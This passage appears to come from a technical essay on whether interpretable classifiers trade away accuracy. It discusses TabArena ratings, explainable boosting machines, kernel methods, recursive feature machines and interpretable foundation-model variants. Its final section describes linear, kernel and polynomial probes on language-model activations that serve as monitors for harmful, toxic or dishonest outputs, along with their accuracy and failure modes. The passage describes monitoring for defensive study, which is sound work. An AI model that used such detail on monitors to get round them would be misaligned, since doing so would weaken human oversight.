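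The EBM and logistic regression entries are averages of many models, not single models that a person would read. TabArena trains eight copies of each configuration on different parts of the data and averages them, and the entries in the table also average several configurations. Averaging linear or additive scores preserves their form, but averaging the resulting probabilities preserves it only approximately. With one configuration instead of several, EBM's rating falls by 34 points and logistic regression's by 43.

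The gap between EBM and the top-ranked model has grown quickly. In the 2025 paper, EBM was rated 1,292 across all 51 data sets, and the leader, a neural network called RealMLP, was rated 1,569. In October 2026, EBM was rated 1,254, and the leader, a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular, was rated 1,957. EBM's expected chance of beating the leader on a data set therefore fell from about 17% to 2%, mostly because the black-box models improved.

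### How the metric changes the verdict

The gap in accuracy between a linear model and the best method can look small or large, depending on how it is measured. On one of Hand's ten data sets, which classifies regions of images, always predicting the same class gives an error rate of 76.0%, linear discriminant analysis 8.3%, and the best method 1.4%. Linear discriminant analysis therefore achieves about 91% of the best method's reduction in error, but its error rate is still about six times as high.

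| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 6.9 points |
| Linear accuracy as a share of the best accuracy | 93% |
| Linear share of the best improvement over guessing | 91% |
| Reduction in errors from using the best method | 83% |

Hand's measure makes the linear classifier look nearly as good as the best method, although the linear classifier makes about six times as many errors. His measure suits a researcher measuring the progress made over decades. The last row is more relevant to a hospital or bank that bears the consequences of each error.

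Elo ratings and average ranks do not reflect the size of the differences between models. A model that beats another by 0.001 AUC on every data set gains as much as one that wins by 0.1. Measures that do reflect size, such as improvability, can therefore order models differently. On TabArena, logistic regression has a higher Elo rating than the default random forest because it wins more often, but its improvability is slightly worse because it tends to lose by larger margins.

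Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lost in Aggregation* that Elo also rewards consistency. They added an imaginary model that came sixth on every TabArena data set, and it ranked first overall. Another imaginary model came first on more than half of the data sets and last on the rest, but it missed the top ten on four of the five main measures. This matters for linear classifiers, which are excellent on some data sets and very poor on others. The error bars on logistic regression's Elo rating span about 190 points, compared with about 80 for EBM.

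Tschalzev and colleagues suggest counting the data sets on which the best model isn't significantly better than a given one. To study the trade-off, a modeller could count those on which no black box significantly beats the best interpretable model. Tschalzev and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant difference might just reflect a weak test, so this count would somewhat favour the interpretable models. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) adds that the error bars on an Elo rating describe average performance over the benchmark, so a modeller can't use them to determine where a model is likely to rank on a new data set.

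Improvability measures the size of the differences between models, but it exaggerates them on data sets where models are almost perfect. If one model has an AUC of 0.9970 and the best has 0.9985, the improvability is 50%, although both models rank almost every pair of cases correctly. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that two data sets with AUCs above 0.997 accounted for most of the difference in improvability between two leading models.

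Improvability also compares each model with whichever entry did best on the test data. This creates the same selection problem as in the 90-data-set study, although TabArena's repeated tests reduce it. As the leaderboard grows, the best entry looks better partly by chance. EBM's improvability across all 51 data sets rose from 14.4% in the 2025 paper to 20.6% in October 2026, and some of this increase may come from the larger number of competitors.

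### How the data sets and the baseline change the verdict

Linear models score much worse when regression data sets are included. On TabArena's classification data, logistic regression is 70 points above the default random forest. Over all 51 data sets, the linear entry is 12 points below the random forest, because linear models come last on the 13 regression sets. This agrees with the clear order that Billa and colleagues found in regression.

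The gap between models also depends on the choice of data sets. *TabAbax* includes results from BeyondArena, a separate collection of 98 classification data sets. The tuned and ensembled random forest leads logistic regression by 115 Elo points on TabArena but by only 13 on BeyondArena, well within the error bars. The forest's expected win rate against logistic regression falls from 66% to 52%.

TabArena's design probably affects the gap too. Erickson and colleagues kept only data sets for which a random split into training and test cases is appropriate. This makes the tests cleaner but excludes the changes over time that Hand expected to cancel small gains. They also added no features by hand, although such features would probably help linear classifiers more than flexible ones. And they excluded very small data sets, which include many cases where a simple model's lower estimation error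 would help it most.

The choice of baseline has the largest effect. The table below shows the expected chance that a black-box model beats an interpretable one on a data set, calculated from the TabArena classification ratings. All models except LimiX-2 are tuned and ensembled.

| Interpretable model | Random forest | xRFM | LightGBM | LimiX-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 66% | 81% | 88% | 99% |
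| EBM | 34% | 53% | 66% | 97% |

Evidence for a trade-off depends on which models are compared. On the same 38 data sets, with standard, well-tuned models, comparing logistic regression with gradient boosting gives strong evidence of a trade-off, but EBM, an interpretable model, usually outperforms a random forest. Conclusions can also change quickly as new models appear. The EBM row shows that it performs fairly evenly against the tree ensembles that dominated earlier benchmarks, but almost always loses to the newest foundation model.

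Tuning can also reverse the ranking. With default settings, the additive model EBM has a rating of 1,245 and the gradient-boosting model LightGBM 1,185, so EBM would win on about 58% of data sets. After tuning and ensembling, LightGBM leads by 114 points. A modeller with little time to tune might therefore get better predictions from EBM, but LightGBM would usually predict better after hundreds of training runs.

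## Models built to be both accurate and readable

Benchmarks compare only existing models, so low scores for today's readable models don't prove that a better one is impossible. A readable model that comes within one point of the best black box on a data set is more direct evidence about the trade-off, because it shows that the accuracy gap there is at most one point. This holds only if the model is really readable, and some of the models below are readable in one respect and opaque in another.

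### Comparing cases on two features at a time

The RBF kernel multiplies the similarities on all features into a single number, so no feature has a contribution of its own. Van Belle and Lisboa, in *White box radial basis function classifiers with component selection for clinical prediction*, write the kernel as an infinite sum, sort the terms by how many features each involves, and drop those with three or more. Their truncated kernel is the average of the ordinary one over every pair of features j and k:

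K(x, x′) = average over pairs of exp(−γ[(xⱼ − xⱼ′)² + (xₖ − xₖ′)²])

In the earlier loan example, past applicant No. 301 earned 20,000 less than the new applicant and matched them in everything else, so their ordinary similarity was 0.135. With the truncated kernel, the two feature pairs that include income give 0.135 each, and the pair of job tenure and missed payments gives 1, so the average is 0.42.

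The kernel is a sum over pairs of features, so the trained score is too. Van Belle and Lisboa split each pair's part of the score into a term for the first feature, a term for the second, and an interaction term for whatever the pair contributes beyond those two. People can plot each single-feature term as a curve and each interaction as a coloured map, so ten features give 10 curves and 45 maps.

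A second stage removes most of these terms. It trains a linear support vector machine with the terms as features, penalizing each weight β and allowing no negative weights. Training then repeats with each weight's penalty reset to 1/(0.005 + cβ). With c = 1, a weight of 0.01 gets a penalty of 67 and a weight of 2 gets a penalty of 0.5, so small weights soon fall to zero. The modeller lowers c to remove more terms and stops before the AUC falls significantly.

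| Problem | AUC, ordinary RBF | AUC, truncated and sparse | Terms kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or with 8 irrelevant features | 0.947 | 0.997 | interaction of features 1 and 2 |
| Simulated risk with one interaction | 0.975 | 0.994 | feature 3, interaction of 1 and 6 |
| Diabetes | 0.826 | 0.826 | glucose, body mass index, age |
| Breast cancer | 0.996 | 0.990 | cell shape, bare nuclei |

Here a single map almost perfectly solves exclusive-or, which no linear classifier can solve. The truncated kernel also beats the ordinary one, probably because an irrelevant feature distorts only the pairs that include it, rather than every distance. The diabetes result is weaker evidence. Kakavand and colleagues found no advantage for an RBF machine over a linear one on diabetes data from the same population, so there may have been no accuracy gap to close. Still, the curves show patterns that a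 single weight can't represent. The estimated risk rises with body mass index up to about 30 and then levels off, and it rises with age until about 50 and then falls.

The method's choice of terms is less stable than its accuracy. For the two medical data sets, the table lists the terms that the method kept in most of ten random splits. On the breast cancer data, three of the ten splits produced a different pair of features. In a simulation with correlated features, six of ten runs kept exactly the two correct terms, and the other four added others. Van Belle and Lisboa suggest keeping the terms that most repetitions select and asking clinicians to choose between models that predict equally well. They also advise using at most 20 features, because computation grows quickly with the number of features.

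### When an ordinary RBF machine is readable

In their 2016 nomogram study, Van Belle and colleagues left the kernel unchanged. They expanded the scores of ordinary RBF kernel machines in the same way, dropped the terms involving three or more features, and checked how often the shortened score gave the same label as the full one.

| Data | γ | C | Test accuracy of full machine | Same label on training cases |
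|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two circles, best setting found | 2 | 0.00001 | 100% | 41% |
| Two circles, wide kernel | 1/128 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Checkerboard | 1/16 | 100,000 | 91% | 56% |
| Overlapping classes | 1/64 | 100 | 75% | 100% |
| Iris flowers | 1/32 | 100 | 96% | 98% |
| Diabetes | 1/128 | 1 | 78% | 100% |

The two-circles rows describe the same problem, in which one class surrounds the other and a third feature is irrelevant. Both machines classify every test case correctly, but only the one with the wide kernel is readable. A modeller who tunes for accuracy alone might pick the unreadable one by chance. Van Belle and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the widest kernel among the settings that reach at least 95% of the best cross-validated performance. This rule can reduce accuracy, although it did not here.

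A wide kernel doesn't always work. On the Swiss roll, where the two classes wind around each other in a spiral, only a narrow kernel predicted well, and the remainder was large at every accurate setting. The simplest remedy was to drop the irrelevant third feature, because the expansion is exact with two features. The checkerboard machine had a fairly wide kernel but still failed, possibly because its C was very large. Keerthi and Lin's analysis implies that a wide kernel stays curved when C is large enough. On the checkerboard, a degree-4 polynomial kernel was more accurate (96%) and also readable (99% agreement).

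These results fit the theory that an RBF machine approaches a linear one as γ shrinks. The machine is readable mostly at settings where it behaves like a simpler model. The method is therefore useful for checking whether a trained kernel machine is more complicated than it looks, but poor at explaining one whose accuracy depends on its complexity.

Even an accurate expansion can be hard to read. Van Belle and colleagues trained a machine with a polynomial kernel of degree 3 on German credit data with three features: account balance, loan duration and loan amount. The shortened score gave the same label as the full one in 99% of cases. The curve for duration falls, so a longer loan seems to make an applicant less creditworthy. For one applicant, extending the loan from 35 to 50 months lowered the duration term by 0.84 points, but raised the interaction with balance by 0.73 and the interaction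 with amount by 0.89. The total score therefore rose by 0.78, although a lender who looked only at the duration curve would have expected it to fall. A logistic regression with interactions was about as accurate on the same three features, at 77% against 76% for the kernel machine.

### Recursive feature machines

The truncated kernel limits which features can act together. A recursive feature machine keeps the full kernel and learns how much each feature should count towards the distance between two cases. The idea comes from Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, who argue that neural networks learn in a similar way, by giving more weight to the features that most affect their output. The procedure is a loop:

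1. Fit a kernel model f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢK(xᵢ, x) to the training data. The weights are a = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is the table of similarities between training cases, y is the list of labels, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the penalty on complexity.
2. At each training case, compute the gradient ∇f(xᵢ), which lists how steeply the prediction changes with each feature.
3. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose to get a matrix, called the outer product, and average these over the n training cases: M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.
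4. Replace the squared distance ‖x − x′‖² in the kernel with (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′), and return to step 1.

Beaglehole and colleagues usually run at most ten rounds and keep the one that predicts held-out data best.

Suppose a lender has two features, income and job tenure, and two past applicants. At the first applicant the slopes are 2 for income and 0 for tenure, and at the second they are 2 and 1. The two outer products average to

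M = [4, 1; 1, 0.5]

with the rows separated by a semicolon. The diagonal holds the average squared slopes, 4 for income and 0.5 for tenure. In the next round, a one-unit difference in income adds eight times as much to the squared distance as a one-unit difference in tenure. A feature with slopes near zero almost drops out, which addresses the plain RBF kernel's sensitivity to irrelevant features. The loop does need the first fit to pick up some signal, because otherwise M mostly reflects noise.

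Squaring also keeps slopes of opposite sign from cancelling. If the two exclusive-or features are coded as −1 and +1 and the score is −x₁x₂, the slope for x₁ is −x₂, which is +1 for half of the cases and −1 for the other half. The average slope is zero, but the average squared slope is 1, so M correctly shows that the feature matters.

The diagonal doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. The off-diagonal entries are also easy to misread, as measures of interaction. They measure whether the prediction tends to move in the same direction when either feature rises, so the entry is 1 for x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction, and zero for −x₁x₂, where the effect of each feature depends entirely on the other.

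### xRFM

xRFM adds a tree to this method, so that different groups of cases can have different matrices. The algorithm fits a quick kernel model to a sample of the data and takes the leading eigenvector v of its matrix M, the combination of features along which predictions vary most. It computes v·x for every case, splits the data at the median, and repeats this on each half until no group has more than 60,000 cases. It then trains a recursive feature machine on each group. A new case follows the same splits to one group, whose machine makes the prediction.

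In a simulation by Beaglehole and colleagues, the outcome depended on one set of three features when a switch feature was positive and on another set when it was negative. xRFM split on the switch and found the right three features on each side. A single recursive feature machine would only have listed all seven features as relevant. Most tabular data sets have fewer than 60,000 cases, though, and on these xRFM fits a single machine without splitting.

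The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on the classification data in TALENT, a collection of 300 tabular data sets. The plain kernel model uses the Laplace kernel, which resembles the RBF kernel but depends on the distance between points instead of the squared distance. CatBoost is a widely used gradient-boosting program.

| Type of problem | Data sets | Logistic regression | Plain kernel | xRFM | CatBoost |
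|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, up to 10,000 cases | 93 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 85.6 | 84.5 |
| Two classes, more than 10,000 cases | 27 | 80.7 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 82.7 |
| Up to ten classes | 68 | 76.7 | 80.4 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| More than ten classes | 12 | 53.8 | 67.9 | 71.8 | 67.9 |

xRFM beats the plain kernel by between two and four points. Learning M probably accounts for much of this, but xRFM also tunes the shape of the kernel. It was the most accurate of the methods tested on TALENT's 100 regression data sets, and close to the best in classification. Newer foundation models have since moved well ahead of it on TabArena.

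xRFM's matrices mostly point to plausible features. The largest diagonal entry for Californian house prices is longitude, which fits the idea that homes near the coast cost more. For breast cancer, it is the average number of concave points on the cell nuclei, a known sign of malignancy. For taxi tips, the pickup location matters in one group of rides and much less in another.

The best evidence that such a matrix can reveal something unexpected comes from a neural network that Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained to detect lipstick in photographs. The network was 90.8% accurate, and its matrix highlighted the eyes. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points when they replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one person, but by 27.2 points when they replaced the eyes. Researchers also use recursive feature machines to probe for concepts inside language models.

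But M summarises a model without reproducing its computation. An xRFM prediction is still a weighted sum over as many as 60,000 training cases, and M doesn't show how much one applicant's income contributed to their prediction. Beaglehole and colleagues call xRFM interpretable, but say that researchers still need to compare these matrices with other explanation methods. xRFM is a black box by the definition of interpretability used so far, which requires that a person can follow the model's own computation, although its built-in summary is helpful.

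### Explainable boosting machines

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) comes closest to meeting that definition without losing much accuracy. It is a form of gradient boosting that cycles through the features, using only one for each small tree.

Suppose 70% of a lender's past applicants repaid. Training starts by predicting a 70% chance of repayment for everyone, so the error is +0.3 for an applicant who repaid and −0.7 for one who defaulted. Suppose the first tree uses only income and splits at 30,000. If half of the applicants below that level repaid, compared with 75% of those above, the average errors are −0.20 and +0.05. In the simplest version, the algorithm multiplies these by a small learning rate, such as 0.01, and adds the result to the income curve, which falls by 0.002 below 30,000 and rises by 0.0005 above. It then recalculates the errors and fits a tree using job tenure,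 then one using missed payments, and then returns to income.

After thousands of rounds, the model contains many trees that use only income. Their sum is also a function of income alone, so it can be drawn as one step-shaped curve. The lender can discard the trees and keep the curve. To score an applicant, the lender looks up one value per feature and adds them, as with a nomogram. Ordinary gradient boosting lets one tree use several features, so its trees can't generally be reduced to one curve per feature. The small steps and the fixed rotation keep the first feature from accounting for everything it could explain, although correlated features still make the individual curves harder to interpret.

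Curves alone can't solve exclusive-or because the scores of the two positive cases must add up to the same total as those of the two negative cases, which is also why a straight line fails. EBMs can therefore include terms for pairs of features. After fitting the curves, the algorithm estimates how much each pair could reduce the remaining error and keeps the most useful pairs. It then fits small trees that use both features of a pair, and the sum of these trees is a grid that can be displayed as a coloured map. EBMs with pair terms still can't represent interactions between three or more features, such as the one in a three-feature parity problem.

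On typical data, most of the accuracy gain over a linear model comes from the curves. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) includes an EBM without pair terms in a comparison on four collections of classification data. I calculated the last column, which shows the share of CatBoost's advantage over logistic regression that the EBM recovers.

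| Collection | Data sets | Logistic regression | EBM, curves only | CatBoost | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 89% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 98% |
| TALENT | 181 | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 67% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 102% |

On these figures, a linear model loses performance mostly by forcing each feature's effect into a straight line, and much less by leaving out interactions. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to logistic regression, because Eisenberg and colleagues replaced categories with arbitrary whole numbers, which suits step-shaped curves and trees better than single weights. They also used fixed settings for all three models and at most 1,600 training cases, and CatBoost might gain more than the others from tuning and extra data.

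EBMs do best with two classes. In 2025, Beaglehole and colleagues reported results on TabArena-Lite, a version of TabArena with fewer test splits. The tuned EBM's rating was 14 points below xRFM's on two-class data, 189 points below on data with more classes, and 430 points below in regression.

An EBM's computation is fully visible. A model with 20 features and no pair terms can be shown in 20 plots, and nothing else affects the score. The plots don't show why a curve has a particular kink, which could reflect a real threshold or a few unusual cases in the training data.

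### KernelICL: weights on past cases

Tabular foundation models now lead the benchmarks, so the hardest test for a readable model is to come close to their accuracy. Two designs from 2026 use a foundation model as a component and make only the last step readable.

The foundation model TabICL converts each row of a table into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, which depends on the other rows and their labels. A small neural network then turns the embedding into a prediction. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace that small network with a kernel. If h(x) is the embedding of a case and the labels are 0 and 1, their model, KernelICL, predicts

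ŷ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ, with wᵢ = K(h(x), h(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ K(h(x), h(xⱼ))

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. If past borrowers who repaid account for 80% of the weight, the model predicts an 80% chance that the applicant will repay.

TabICL normally processes labelled rows and new rows differently, so a labelled applicant and an identical new one could have different embeddings. Miftachov and colleagues pass the labelled rows through the network a second time as if they were new, which makes distances between labelled and new rows meaningful. They then retrain the network and the kernel step together on artificial tables.

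They tested three kernels on 55 two-class data sets: a Gaussian kernel, the dot product of two embeddings, which measures how closely they align, and a kernel that gives equal weight to the k nearest cases. They used perplexity, exp(−Σwᵢ log wᵢ), to measure how many cases a reader would have to inspect. It equals 5 when five cases share the weight equally, and 2.8 when three cases have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The last column gives the average perplexity as a share of the training set.

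| Model | Accuracy | Share of training cases |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, average of 32 runs | 83.33% | |
| TabICL, single run | 83.05% | |
| TabICL retrained with a neural last step | 82.91% | |
| KernelICL, dot product | 82.88% | 28.8% |
| KernelICL, Gaussian | 82.87% | 28.6% |
| KernelICL, nearest cases, tuned k | 82.79% | 11.9% |
| CatBoost | 81.47% | |
| KernelICL, five nearest cases | 81.28% | 0.3% |

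The dot-product version is within 0.2 points of a single run of TabICL and 0.45 points below the average of 32 runs. The retrained TabICL in the third row is the fairest comparison, because it had the same extra training and differs only in the last step. The kernel version is at most 0.12 points below the retrained TabICL.

But at 28.8%, a prediction from 1,000 training cases spreads its weight about as widely as an equal average of 288 of them, so a reader can't inspect all the weights. Using only the five nearest cases makes the list short enough to read. Accuracy falls about 1.5 points below the tuned version but stays almost level with CatBoost on default settings. This may be the more impressive result for a lender who wants to justify decisions by precedent.

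In the RBF loan example, anyone could recompute the similarity between two applicants from their incomes, job tenures and missed payments. In KernelICL, similarity is the distance between two embeddings, each a list of 512 numbers from a transformer, and none of those numbers has a known meaning. A lender can see that No. 12 received the most weight but cannot find out why.

Miftachov and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the similarities are sensible. On diabetes data, the five patients KernelICL ranked nearest to a new patient were much closer to that patient in glucose and body mass index, both established risk factors, than the five nearest by ordinary distance. They were further away in insulin and skin thickness. KernelICL classified 75.3% of the 154 test patients correctly, against 68.8% for ordinary nearest neighbours, a difference of ten patients. The comparison of neighbours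 shows which features they tend to share on one data set, but doesn't explain any single match.

### TICL³: a linear rule for each case

TICL³, by Eisenberg and colleagues, gives weights on features instead. It builds on TabICLv2, the successor to TabICL, and fits two linear models:

1. TabICLv2 predicts class probabilities for every training case and produces an embedding for each, without access to that case's own label.
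2. A shared linear model learns to reproduce these probabilities from the original features.
3. For a new case, TICL³ finds the 400 training cases with the most similar embeddings.
4. A second linear model learns the shared model's remaining errors on those 400 cases, with more weight on the closest ones.
5. TICL³ adds the two sets of weights and uses the resulting linear rule to score the new case.

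Suppose the shared model has a weight of 0.10 on standardised income and −0.15 on missed payments, and the correction for one applicant adds 0.02 and 0.05 to these weights. The combined weights are 0.12 and −0.10. If the applicant is 1.5 standard deviations above average in income and 1 above average in missed payments, the contributions are +0.18 and −0.10. With a baseline of 0.60, the score for repayment is 0.68. TICL³ sets any score below 0 to 0 and any score above 1 to 1, then rescales the scores of all classes so they add up to 1.

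Across 386 evaluations, TICL³ was on average 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2, with the gap ranging from 0.3 points on TabArena-Lite to 1.6 on CC-18. It beat CatBoost in 266 of the evaluations. The evaluations used the same four collections as the EBM comparison, with the same limit of 1,600 training cases, so they don't show how the gap with TabICLv2 changes on large tables.

The high accuracy depends on the correction. On ten data sets, the shared linear model alone reached 76.1% accuracy, and adding the correction raised this to 89.9%. The correction without the shared model did slightly better, at 90.2%, but every feature weight was zero in 32% of the cases examined. In those cases the prediction came entirely from the baseline, which is an average of TabICLv2's predictions for the neighbours. Adding the shared model gave every case some non-zero weights, but the baseline still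 differs from case to case, and the feature contributions don't explain why it is high or low.

Eisenberg and colleagues also tested whether the weights identify the right features, using four artificial problems in which the relevant features vary from case to case. They told each method how many features were relevant and used F1 score to measure how well its picks matched the true set. TICL³ averaged 0.54, the highest of the four interpretable models. LIME, which explains a black box by fitting a simple model around one prediction, averaged 0.71 when applied to TabICLv2. Three other after-the-fact methods also beat TICL³. Eisenberg and colleagues don't treat these methods as direct competitors, because the scores they give features play no part in making a prediction. But the results show that weights that exactly determine a model's output can still be a worse guide to the relevant features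 than an after-the-fact explanation.

One reason may be that the rules in these problems involve products and squares, which a straight line fits badly even among similar cases. Another may be how the neighbours are selected. In three of the problems, a switch feature determines which of two rules applies. If all 400 neighbours have the same switch setting, the switch can get a weight near zero, even though it helped decide which cases became neighbours.

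The same could happen with a loan. If TabICLv2 groups applicants largely by postcode, an applicant's neighbours may nearly all live in the same area. Postcode would then hardly vary among them and could get a weight of zero, even though the baseline and every other weight would depend on where the applicant lives. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a zero weight doesn't mean the prediction is independent of that feature. They also note that a small change in a case can replace some of its neighbours and shift the explanation substantially.

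## Linear and kernel probes inside language models

KernelICL and TICL³ fit a simple last step to the numbers inside a foundation model. Researchers do something similar with language models to detect what a text contains. A language model such as Llama or Gemma splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Dozens of layers update this list in turn. A probe is a small classifier that uses the activations at one layer as features to predict whether a concept, such as toxic language or a false statement, is present. The researcher runs labelled texts through the language model, saves the activations and trains the probe on them, leaving the language model unchanged.

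### Why researchers prefer linear probes

A linear probe computes the score w·z + b, where z is the list of activations. The weights w form a list of the same length, so they define a direction in the space of activations. The score depends only on how far z lies along this direction. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* uses the simplest version, in which the direction runs from the average activations of safe texts to the average for harmful ones. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many high-level concepts correspond to single directions like this.

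A linear probe is harder to interpret than the loan model because the weight on a single activation usually has no plain meaning. Researchers can name only the direction as a whole, and the name they take from the training labels can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression to tell ChatGPT's writing from human writing, then ran it on more than 2.5 million tokens of other text, where it responded most strongly to punctuation. In the training data, the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

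A flexible probe's high score might reflect what the probe has learned to compute rather than what the network represents. Suppose a network encodes two facts about a text along two separate directions but never computes whether exactly one of them is true. An RBF probe could learn this exclusive-or rule from the labels and apply it perfectly, but a linear probe could not. When a linear probe does detect a concept, its success is therefore better evidence that the network already represents that concept in a usable form.

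*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) cites several responses to this problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, which give each word a random label so that a probe can succeed only by memorising. A probe that does well on the real task and badly on the control task is more informative than one that does well on both. Pimentel and others suggested reporting a probe's accuracy together with its complexity. The problem matters less to a company that only wants to block harmful requests, since a probe that works out the answer itself is just as useful for that purpose.

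### Directions from a kernel probe

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and others, uses the recursive feature machine as a probe. It gets a direction from this nonlinear probe by taking the leading eigenvector of M, the average outer product of the probe's gradients. For the earlier two-feature example, M = [4, 1; 1, 0.5], the leading eigenvector is about (0.97, 0.26) and accounts for 95% of the total squared slope. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so labelled examples are needed to determine which sign indicates that the concept is present.

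For a linear probe, every gradient equals w, so this method returns the direction of w. For exclusive-or with features coded as −1 and +1, M is the identity matrix and no direction stands out. The method can therefore summarise a curved probe by one direction only if the probe's predictions vary mainly along that direction.

Beaglehole and colleagues also combined layers by finding directions at each layer, measuring how far each text's activations lie along them, and training a second classifier on those measurements. The table gives F1 scores on AgentHarm (harmful requests to AI agents), ToxicChat (toxic messages) and TruthGen (dishonest answers). The methods in the last two columns use linear regression as the second classifier and differ only in how they find the directions.

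| Test | Language model | Linear regression, best layer | Logistic regression, best layer | Kernel, best layer | Linear directions, all layers | Kernel directions, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.564 | 0.814 | 0.798 | 0.815 |
| AgentHarm | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.669 | 0.731 | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.847 |
| AgentHarm | Gemma 2 9B | 0.684 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.725 | 0.788 |
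| ToxicChat | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.648 | 0.609 | 0.566 | 0.687 | 0.645 |
| ToxicChat | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.734 | 0.683 | 0.686 | 0.754 | 0.733 |
| ToxicChat | Gemma 2 9B | 0.672 | 0.676 | 0.627 | 0.710 | 0.705 |
| TruthGen | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.881 | 0.884 | 0.890 |
| TruthGen | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.905 |
| TruthGen | Gemma 2 9B | 0.871 | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.885 | 0.888 |

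With all layers combined, kernel directions do better on AgentHarm, worse on ToxicChat and about the same on TruthGen. They lead by an average of 0.5 points over the nine rows. The detector in the last column is also linear, because a weighted sum of positions along fixed directions is itself a weighted sum of activations. Using a kernel machine for the second step as well raised the smaller Llama's ToxicChat score from 0.645 to 0.722 but lowered its AgentHarm score from 0.815 to 0.689.

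The two linear methods sometimes differ more from each other than from the kernel. On AgentHarm with the smaller Llama, they are 22 points apart, although both draw a flat boundary. Because AgentHarm has only a few hundred harmful requests and the probes use thousands of activations, many flat boundaries fit the training data perfectly. The training method therefore largely determines which one a probe uses.

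According to UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements*, the published version of the study covers 512 concepts in five classes and includes Llama and Deepseek models. Many concepts are so easy to detect that the shape of the decision boundary does not matter. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), a kernel probe at the best layer was 100% accurate in every model on at least seven of 11 tasks, such as recognising maths problems or programming questions. A linear probe might well match that accuracy on these tasks.

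### Logistic regression on 113 data sets

Kantamneni and colleagues compared five kinds of probe on 113 two-class data sets, with tasks such as spotting spam, recognising Python code and telling whether a headline ran on the front page. The probes were logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, gradient boosting and a small neural network. They trained each probe on up to 1,024 examples, using the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. At the layer where these probes worked best, logistic regression had the highest test AUC more often than any other method.

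This is good evidence that a linear probe is hard to beat with limited data, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. The tuning also favoured logistic regression. Each method got ten tuning trials, which is plenty for logistic regression's single penalty but few for gradient boosting's eight hyperparameters. The comparison didn't include an RBF kernel.

The study's main purpose was to test a more readable kind of probe. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, in which each entry is supposed to represent one concept. A person might be able to interpret the weights of a logistic regression on 16 or 128 of these entries. Kantamneni and colleagues added such probes to the five other methods and used validation data to choose the best method for each data set. They selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 data sets,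 and average test performance fell slightly.

The choice of tokens mattered more. When autoencoder probes could use every token, they beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of data sets, up from 2.2%. Kantamneni and colleagues then let the ordinary probes use every token too, with one weight vector to score each token and another to decide how much each token counts. The autoencoder probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, therefore calls for a study that varies how probes combine tokens and how flexible the probes are, while keeping the language model, layer, data and tuning budget fixed.

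*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also reports higher accuracy when the researcher prompts the language model with a question about the text before probing its activations. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compares linear probes with a more flexible detector that retrains the language model's final layer. The linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the language model's size, while the retrained layer beat a classifier 25% of the language model's size. The extra flexibility clearly helped here, although the retrained layer can also combine information across tokens in ways that a simple probe can't.

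### Polynomial probes

Oldfield and colleagues extended the linear probe one degree at a time:

s = b + w·z + Σᵣ λᵣ(uᵣ·z)² + Σᵣ μᵣ(vᵣ·z)³ + …

Each added term measures how far the activations lie along a learned direction, raises the result to a power and multiplies it by a weight. For Gemma 3 27B, which has 5,376 activations per token, a full table of pairwise weights would have about 29 million entries. With 64 directions for each degree, the squared terms need only 344,128 parameters.

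Training starts with an ordinary linear probe and freezes it, then adds the squared terms and freezes those, and so on up to the fifth degree. The first two terms are therefore identical to the linear probe. White and others had already used a polynomial kernel as a probe in 2021, but the kernel trick gives only the total score. With separate terms, a monitor can stop early. For example, if the linear part gives a 0.95 probability of harm, the monitor can accept it, and if it gives 0.6, the monitor can add the squared terms. Stopping early often matched the full polynomial's performance with only slightly more computation than the linear probe.

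The main experiment used WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, with 86,800 for training and about 1,700 for testing. The table gives test F1 scores as percentages. The neural network has about as many weights as the polynomial.

| Language model | Linear | Small neural network | Polynomial | Polynomial minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | +0.83 |
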